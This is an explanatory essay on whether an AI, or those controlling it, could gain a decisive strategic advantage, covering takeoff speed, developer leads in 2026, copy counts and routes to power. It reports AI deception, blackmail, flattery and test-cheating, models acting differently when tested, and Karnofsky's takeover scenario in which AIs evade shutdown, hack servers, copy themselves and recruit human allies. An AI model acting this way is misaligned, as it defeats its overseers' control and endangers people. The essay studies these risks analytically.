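# Decisive strategic advantage from AI, and whether an AI's exploitable flaws would let humans resist it

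## The question and the background it needs

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that the first artificial intelligence (AI) to far exceed human thinking might gain such a lead, for itself or for whoever controls it. Critics reply that even very capable systems still have weaknesses, which people could exploit to resist them.

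The dispute concerns an AI that can out-think every government, army and company on Earth, and that either turns hostile or works faithfully for one state against all the others. The people on the losing side would look for weaknesses to exploit. The AI might misread a certain kind of image or go wrong when a request is worded oddly, and it might still need power stations and factories that take months to build. The two camps disagree about whether such weaknesses would save anyone.

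In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a firmer conclusion by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which are physically stronger but would still lose if they all banded together against humanity. The essay concedes that nobody can say how a far more intelligent AI would win, and compares this to playing a chess grandmaster, where a novice can expect to lose without knowing which moves will bring that about.

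By contrast, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that war is so competitive, and armies work so hard to adapt to one another, that even "a perfect intelligence" would find few easy victories. The comparison with chess, where players start level and skill alone decides the game, does leave out the possibility that one side starts a war owning nearly all the factories.

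### Models, agents and copies

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers arrange simple calculating units in layers, a structure known as a neural network, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. The weights are set by training, not chosen by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes the process. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the mistake and adjusts the weights to make such mistakes smaller. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others.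 Human judges supply some of those rewards, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer by itself.

When developers find a fault in a trained model, they can train it further and see whether the fault goes away. The model has no faulty line that they could look up and rewrite, as a programmer could in ordinary software such as a payroll program.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, and lets it run in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it with little supervision. An agent can therefore do harm, or win a war, in ways that a program that only answers questions cannot.

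Because a model is a file, its owner can run copies of it on many machines at once. The number of copies can be enormous, since training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year gives the number of copies that the same amount of computation could run for a year each. The training hardware can supply that much computation again in the time the training took. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, did this calculation for a hypothetical AI of about 2036 that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He got several hundred million copies running for about a year each, which is more than a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Amodei speaks of millions of copies, on hardware projected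 for about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His figure is lower partly because its date is earlier, and Karnofsky's number grows the later such an AI arrives. The speed of Amodei's copies makes up some of the remaining difference.

Both figures rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet. But Karnofsky's main point is that the AI would not need to be cleverer than people, because that many copies with ordinary human ability, acting together, would already threaten civilisation. Copying also creates a shared weakness. All the copies have the same weights, so they are all prone to any mistake that one of them makes reliably.

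### Misalignment

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model by rewarding its outputs and cannot write a goal directly into its weights. The model may therefore come out of training with a disposition that earned high scores there but leads to different behavior later. Amodei compares training to growing something rather than building it, and reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, flattery of the user, and cheating on tasks by hacking the software that sets them.

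People disagree about how far this could go. One argument, at least twenty years old, is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power in general and will eventually seek it from humanity. Amodei doesn't accept this as a proof because he thinks it hides too many assumptions, above all that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find in their models a jumble of humanlike characters absorbed from human writing. He accepts a looser argument that models develop odd behaviour for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. For example, a model might take its idea of how AIs behave from the many stories in which they rebel. Amodei runs a company that sells these models and so has an interest in the milder view, but that view still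 includes "existential danger".

Testing does not settle the matter either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model that behaves well in testing may behave differently afterwards.

People who argue about a decisive advantage often set aside where an AI's hostile goal would come from. Karnofsky openly assumes that "for some weird reason" AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. A decisive advantage also doesn't require a hostile AI, since a perfectly obedient one could give control of the world to the person it obeys.

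### Who would hold the advantage

That person, company, or state is the second possible holder of a decisive advantage, and the argument that they could gain one differs from the argument that the AI itself could.

An AI acting on its own initially owns nothing, and whoever owns its hardware can switch it off. Karnofsky therefore discusses at length how a population of AIs might get property where they are safe from shutdown. They might persuade, bribe or threaten people into renting servers for them, or pretend to do ordinary work on a company's machines while using them for their own ends. Someone could notice at any step. People who control an AI avoid most of these difficulties because they already own the data centre and have lawyers, and perhaps an army, to protect it. They also don't need the AI to be misaligned, since a model that follows instructions is enough.

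It is unclear who those people would be. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, identifies two leading states, the United States, which had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China, which had 15 percent. But private companies build the models. Segal writes that a company with a superintelligent AI could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, and points to a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a sign that nobody has settled whether firms or the state should govern the technology. A small group or even one person could also hold the advantage. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks how long somebody would need to control a superintelligence to profit from it, and whether a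 rogue employee could do so in a few hours, or the leaders of a military coup in a few days.

Rivalry between AI developers also offers more protection against a state or company seeking dominance than against AIs seeking it for themselves. A state or company would face opposition from its competitors' AIs. Karnofsky doubts that rivalry helps against the AIs themselves. If AIs with different owners shared an interest against humans and coordinated, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people, however many owners there were. That is a big assumption, but it explains why some writers are reassured when several companies have models of similar strength and others are not.

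How useful a weakness in the AI is also depends on who holds the advantage. If an AI has turned on its own developers, they may still have its weights and can test a copy at leisure until they find something that breaks it. A country facing a rival's AI probably has no copy to test, and the rival's engineers will be working to fix any flaw the country exploits.

### Superintelligence, and where AI stood in December 2026

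Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that people who forecast its arrival usually mean AIs that can do approximately everything better than a human can. This is a slightly weaker definition, since it doesn't require the AI to be better by a large margin.

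In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents and perform best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested public models and reported that their abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some experts expected superintelligence very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that unless developers deliberately slowed down, 2027 would probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to its whole staff of human researchers. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AIs better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist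 before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

The biggest reason for these forecasts was another METR study, of work inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

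Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed the findings but later changed position. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models rather than go back to an older one. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount, which Tadepalli estimates is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the rest.

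Tadepalli's other objection bears more directly on world domination. Faster AI research doesn't show that AI is improving at other things. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data to excel at the many other skills needed to rule the world, such as diplomacy and logistics. METR's November tests give this some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. It is unclear whether this gap will last, given how quickly AI's other abilities have improved.

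### Limits and flaws

"Weakness" can mean two quite different things in this debate, and writers on both sides slide between them.

A limit is a bound on what any mind could achieve in a given situation, however capable it is. In noughts and crosses, for example, even the cleverest person alive cannot beat an attentive ten-year-old, because the game always ends in a draw when both sides play correctly. The draw results from the rules of the game, not from a flaw in the cleverer player's thinking. Perry World House describes a limit when it argues that war would frustrate even a perfect intelligence, and so does Amodei when he remarks that an AI thinking at many times human speed may still have to wait for the physical world to respond.

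A flaw is an error that an AI makes but a less capable mind would avoid. People make such errors too. A surgeon who can rebuild a heart valve might read out a bank password to a stranger on the phone, when a twelve-year-old would have hung up. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of AI models "jagged" because models that answer expert-level science questions have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Amateurs have beaten Go programs stronger than any human champion, using a trick that a moderately good human player would see through.

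The two kinds of weakness could help people resist an AI in different ways. Further training can't remove a limit, but the limit applies to humans too. If the course of a war is unpredictable, human generals can't predict it either, and the AI may still guess better than they do. A limit protects people only where even the best result it allows the AI falls short of victory. A flaw is specific to the AI, and a much weaker opponent can exploit it, but only after someone finds it and before the AI or its owners fix it.

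Today's flaws are also hard to use as evidence about future AI, because a model that cannot count apples in a photograph is not a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not rule out such mistakes, though one could argue that a real superintelligence would by definition not make them. His definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains, so an intellect could far surpass humanity in nearly all of them and still make a mistake that a child would not.

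## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and how large a lead it needs

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could dictate the future. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group, whose members argued over nearly every part of it.

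Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An advantage can also disappear much faster. An AI model might give its owner a decisive advantage while nobody else has anything like it, but no advantage a year later, once other companies have caught up. Testing a model in isolation therefore can't show that its owner has a decisive advantage.

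The definition covers what someone could do, and Bostrom treats whether a project would use its advantage as a separate question. This makes the advantage hard to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rival countries may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A country could have a decisive advantage without knowing it, or start a war because it wrongly believed it had one.

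Dominating others is also harder than destroying them. A country with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin another country without being able to govern it, and an AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the same attack would not have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require being safe from every existing and future attack.

Later writers have changed the definition in ways that affect how large a lead is needed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. A state that conquered the world and lost it to a revolt ten years later would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) measures the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 (winning the race brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic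 Risk* (2025) assumes that whoever first builds AI with general human-level ability will dominate the runner-up completely. That assumption is convenient for a mathematical model, but whether the first to build such AI would dominate is the question in dispute.

### Singletons, catastrophes and coalitions of AIs

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons, and Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A singleton is therefore an outcome, and a decisive advantage is only one way of reaching it. Countries could form a singleton by treaty without any country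 having had a decisive advantage, and a country with a decisive advantage could choose not to form one. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

Kaj Sotala thinks the focus on world domination leaves out other ways an AI could cause a disaster. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI could gain this kind of advantage without being superhuman at everything, if it were good enough at something like biological warfare or hacking.

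Such an AI might also attack before it was ready. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to attack even when its chance of success is slim, if waiting would make that chance slimmer. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people. So exploiting an AI's flaws might stop it from ruling the world but not from killing a large part of the population.

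Military planners usually have in mind one state's ability to defeat a particular rival, which is a narrower goal than world domination. Against a nuclear power, this would mean finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that nothing could get through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such plans even if a superintelligence drew them up. A state that succeeded would still have to deal with every other country, though many might give in after seeing the rival's defeat.

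Many AIs could also hold a decisive advantage jointly, even if none of them had one alone. Grace notes that all the copies of a program could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would own them and use them for different ends, as happens with most new technologies. Karnofsky's scenario is the exception, because in it the AIs coordinate against their owners.

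### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made, yet it did not conquer the world. Either it had a decisive strategic advantage and chose not to use it, or its monopoly never gave it one.

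Readers of Grace's summary argued for both views. One thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had in the first year, built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and then dominated the world. American diplomacy gives this reading some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology under an international body. A government seeking conquest would probably not have offered this. The Soviet Union refused because communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations.

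Another reader replied that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union. It had recovered from worse in 1941 and 1942, when it lost a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans. There were no long-range missiles, so American bombers would have had to get past a fairly good Soviet air force, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third reader added that even if the United States had won, staying in control would have been very hard.

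The size of the American stockpile supports the sceptics' view. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring about a surrender.

So the United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage, although it came closer to one each year. It alone had the atomic bomb, but it needed most of its four-year monopoly to build a large arsenal, and by then the Soviet Union had a bomb too. Anyone hoping to dominate the world with AI would face the same difficulty, because their lead would have to last longer than it takes to turn better AI into weapons, factories or political control.

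The American decision not to attack is also weak evidence about what an AI would do. One of Grace's readers thought the United States would probably have refused an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, whereas an AI without a human fear of loss might accept it. Bostrom similarly expects that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

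### A fast takeoff

Bostrom calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence the takeoff, and his argument for a decisive advantage is mostly about how long the takeoff lasts. In his historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If the leading AI project is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader would have a superintelligence more than five months before its nearest rival began its takeoff.

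A somewhat slower takeoff might not help the rival much. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that the gap also depends on things like how quickly ideas spread and whether a government seizes the project. He also thinks copying takes time, so even a rival watching the leader closely might need months to change its approach.

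A lead of a given length matters more when AI progress is faster. Suppose that capability, meaning the amount of useful research a project's AIs can do in a month, doubles every *D* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead then has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's capability. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of six months, the ratio is 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a ratio of 2^3, or 8.

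| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 128 |

A ratio of 1.4 is like having seven researchers to a rival's five, and few people would expect that to decide a war. A ratio of 128 might decide one if the leader can turn thinking into power quickly enough.

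Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom's argument, and Grace published the reply with her summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and because an inventor usually gains more from selling an invention than from hiding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

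That figure depends heavily on the size of the team. A developer with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same output. One of Grace's readers also objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that theft was more likely to go the other way, with a government confiscating the assets of a company that had grown too strong. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

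### A slower takeoff

Christiano expected AI to transform the world more gradually, in a process like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, accepted Christiano's forecast but disputed that conclusion. He put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

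Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how large a lead is needed. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should win about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo applied this rating system to countries at war and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo concluded that several times in the past 300 years, a country with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required falls to between three years and about four months, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

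Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and these are guesses about hypothetical wars. The German army of 1939 would surely have beaten any army of 1910, but it is less clear that Germany, with 80 million people, could then have garrisoned every continent.

Kokotajlo also explains how one project could stay ahead when the rest of the world makes far more discoveries. In his model, each project either publishes the ideas it discovers, so that everyone can use them, or hoards them for its own use. The leader is therefore the project with the largest hoard, even if its rivals together discover ten times as much. Its hoard also grows faster than the second-best project's, because it makes discoveries slightly faster.

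Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a follower also needs only a tenth of the time to catch up on a given number of ideas.

The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. If capability doubles every six months, a leader three months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If progress then becomes six times as fast, capability doubles every month. When each project speeds up only once its own AI is good enough to help with the research, the follower still reaches every milestone three months after the leader, and the ratio rises to 8. If the speed-up instead comes from ideas and tools that everyone gets on the same day, the follower remains half a doubling behind, which now takes only two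 weeks to make up, and the ratio stays at 1.4.

Kokotajlo compares the leader in AI development and a rival to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. Under those conditions, he writes, keeping a three-year lead through takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

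He still thinks that a shorter lead is enough when technology moves faster, and that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much of the acceleration stays inside one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If only Anthropic had sped up, it would have gained a year's worth of ordinary progress on its competitors every year. But its competitors also use AI in their research, so its real gain must be smaller.

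Christiano and Kokotajlo also turned out to disagree less than they had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not fighting the United States. The company's own AIs would probably have gained control of it first.

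Some of Grace's readers cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as a precedent, since each began with a few hundred men and ended with the fall of an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from European diseases and from local peoples who rebelled and joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by acting as strategic adviser to one side in a world war. On this view, an AI needs a lead only over whoever could stop its next step, which may be much easier to get than a lead over the whole world.

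### Why a lead might not be enough, or might not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being slightly ahead could ever be decisive. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) People who want their country to race for AGI seem to assume that at some level of AI capability, an AI's owner could dominate everyone one level below. But there may be no such level. If the levels are numbered from 1 upwards, perhaps the owner of a level-30 AI could dominate rivals at level 15 but not at level 29.

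This is a good objection to the idea of a finishing line, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. If each level is a doubling of capability, fifteen levels take seven and a half years when capability doubles every six months, and fifteen months when it doubles every month. Nobody is likely to keep a seven-year lead, but a fifteen-month lead is at least imaginable, so the strength of the objection depends on how fast capability grows.

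Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think that leads will stay short. Additional spending on computing power and data brings smaller and smaller improvements, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their models on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. The White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 to train its Kimi K3 model. The main exception would be an AI that discovered much better training methods and used them to build a successor that discovered even better ones. Nobody knows how long that could continue before it also brought diminishing returns.

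A rival could also catch up by stealing the model, since anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would protect a company against a determined attack by a powerful state. Experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Under those conditions, a state with good spies could quickly erase a lead of any size.

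A stolen model would not make the two sides equal, however. The thief needs chips to run it, and by Segal's figures the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, so it could run about five times as many copies of the same model. The stolen model also goes out of date. If the original owner's capability doubles every month, it will be four times that of the stolen version after two months, unless the thief can improve its copy just as quickly. The thief would therefore have to keep stealing newer versions or have a strong research programme of its own.

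Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent as research accelerates, because people and institutions will still work much as they do now. A secret kept for two years would therefore protect far more progress than it does today. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he attributes this to an entire economy being much harder to keep secret than a single AI project.

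The comparison with the bomb should not much reassure a leading AI developer, though. After Soviet spies stole designs, their country still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief with a copy of a model's weights has no such work left to do. AI is also getting better at hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, reported a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The browser's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and it isn't clear which side will gain more. But Kokotajlo's assumption that spying will stay at about its present pace now looks optimistic for anyone trying to guard a lead.

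Besides theft, a rival could try to sabotage the leader's data centres. The leader might also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very fast takeoff, the kind most likely to put one country far ahead, would also be the hardest to manage safely. This is a strong argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is impossible, because the AI itself might end up holding it.

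### How far apart developers were in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's count, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months.

The gaps between the leading American companies were small. In May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159 in Epoch AI's data, Google's scored 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. A difference of three or four points is about three months of progress at the usual rate, and the margins of error were larger than the differences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and all three were still near the front in December.

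The gap between countries was wider. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Its figures run to at least the end of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot published those tests itself, so they probably make K3 look better than it is.

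Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how close a rival can get to the frontier without stealing anything. Epoch AI put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in the first part of 2026. In October 2026 it estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to calculate a gap of 3.4 months in mid-2026. That gap had ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

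None of these numbers is precise. Epoch AI gives the gap in early 2026 as four months or 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests, which would mean the usual figures understate the gap.

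A developer can also be further ahead in one skill than in general ability. The newsletter *AI Radar #31* reports Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend at turning software weaknesses into working attacks. This kind of lead deserves more attention than overall scores because, as Sotala argues, an AI could do enormous harm with one or two crucial abilities.

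Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a gap of that size could be decisive only if technology were advancing about 50 to 120 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If capability doubled every six months, the leader would be 1.4 to 2.2 times as capable as the follower, which is a useful commercial lead but nowhere near enough for world domination. The estimates compare only released models, so a company that kept its best models secret, as Kokotajlo expects the leaders to do at some point, would appear closer to its rivals than it was.

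## How cognitive scale is supposed to become power

A lead in AI wins a conflict only if its holder can turn the AI's thinking into money, weapons, allies or control of other people's machines. Arguments that this would happen start from the AI's cognitive scale, which is how much thinking it can apply through its speed, number of copies and quality of thought.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

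Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, one for each source of scale. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom argues that any of them could in time build the other two, so the differences matter most at the start.

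He thinks a machine could physically run at least a million times as fast as a brain. Light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, calculates in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that a group of AI scientists with no advantage except this speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Amodei forecasts a far smaller speedup, to 10 to 100 times human speed.

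Quality is much harder to measure. Bostrom remarks that even if somebody could show that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might only be extremely good at IQ tests.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, comes from two assumptions. Training the first AI that can do any remote job takes 10^30 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation used in training could run

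10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

copies for a year each, or roughly 300 million. If training took a whole year, the same machines could run that many copies at once. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as powerful, and they could run more than a billion.

Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computation such an AI would need. His figure for running the AI is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training it is about ten times the computation Cotra expected to be available in 2036. Undoing both adjustments would cut the result a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies, though an AI trained with a tenth of the computation would be less likely to match people. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher number than his,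 because they imply a much larger training run at a later date. The estimate is therefore very rough, although even 3 million tireless experts would be a formidable workforce.

In 2022 Karnofsky treated 2036 as a fairly early date for such an AI, but some forecasters now expect it much sooner. That would lower his estimate, because less hardware would exist by then. The computing power each copy needs has also become harder to define. Since late 2024 developers have offered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The same machines can run many copies that reason briefly or fewer that reason for longer.

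We can now roughly estimate what it would cost to run many copies of an AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a hacking test in November 2026, the model typically worked for 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing. That is about $11 an hour, or $95,000 for a year of continuous work. At this price, a million copies would cost $95 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Karnofsky's 300 million would cost about $29 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. The price presumably includes OpenAI's profit, and computing is getting cheaper, but for now nobody could afford hundreds of millions of copies.

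### The argument from scale to power

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI with more cognitive scale has more of certain practical capacities.
2. Those capacities win resources, such as money, computers and human helpers.
3. An AI that is strong in one capacity can use it to acquire the rest.

Bostrom lists six capacities that matter: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He gives special weight to self-improvement because an AI that could make itself more intelligent might then gain the other five.

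Karnofsky describes another route, for a world in which people have built human-level AI but run very little of it. A single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and the copies recruit a few human allies. With their help, the AI makes money on the financial markets, rents more servers and runs more copies. Karnofsky borrows a comparison from the researcher Carl Shulman, who likens the computers for rent in such a world to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". To an outsider, the AI's operation might look like an ordinary investment firm.

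Each step in this story needs a different skill, so an AI that was excellent at hacking but could not win anyone's trust might get stuck early. MIRI considers it an open question whether an AI that rapidly improved its own programming would improve as much at other things or lag far behind in them.

### Hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the British government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

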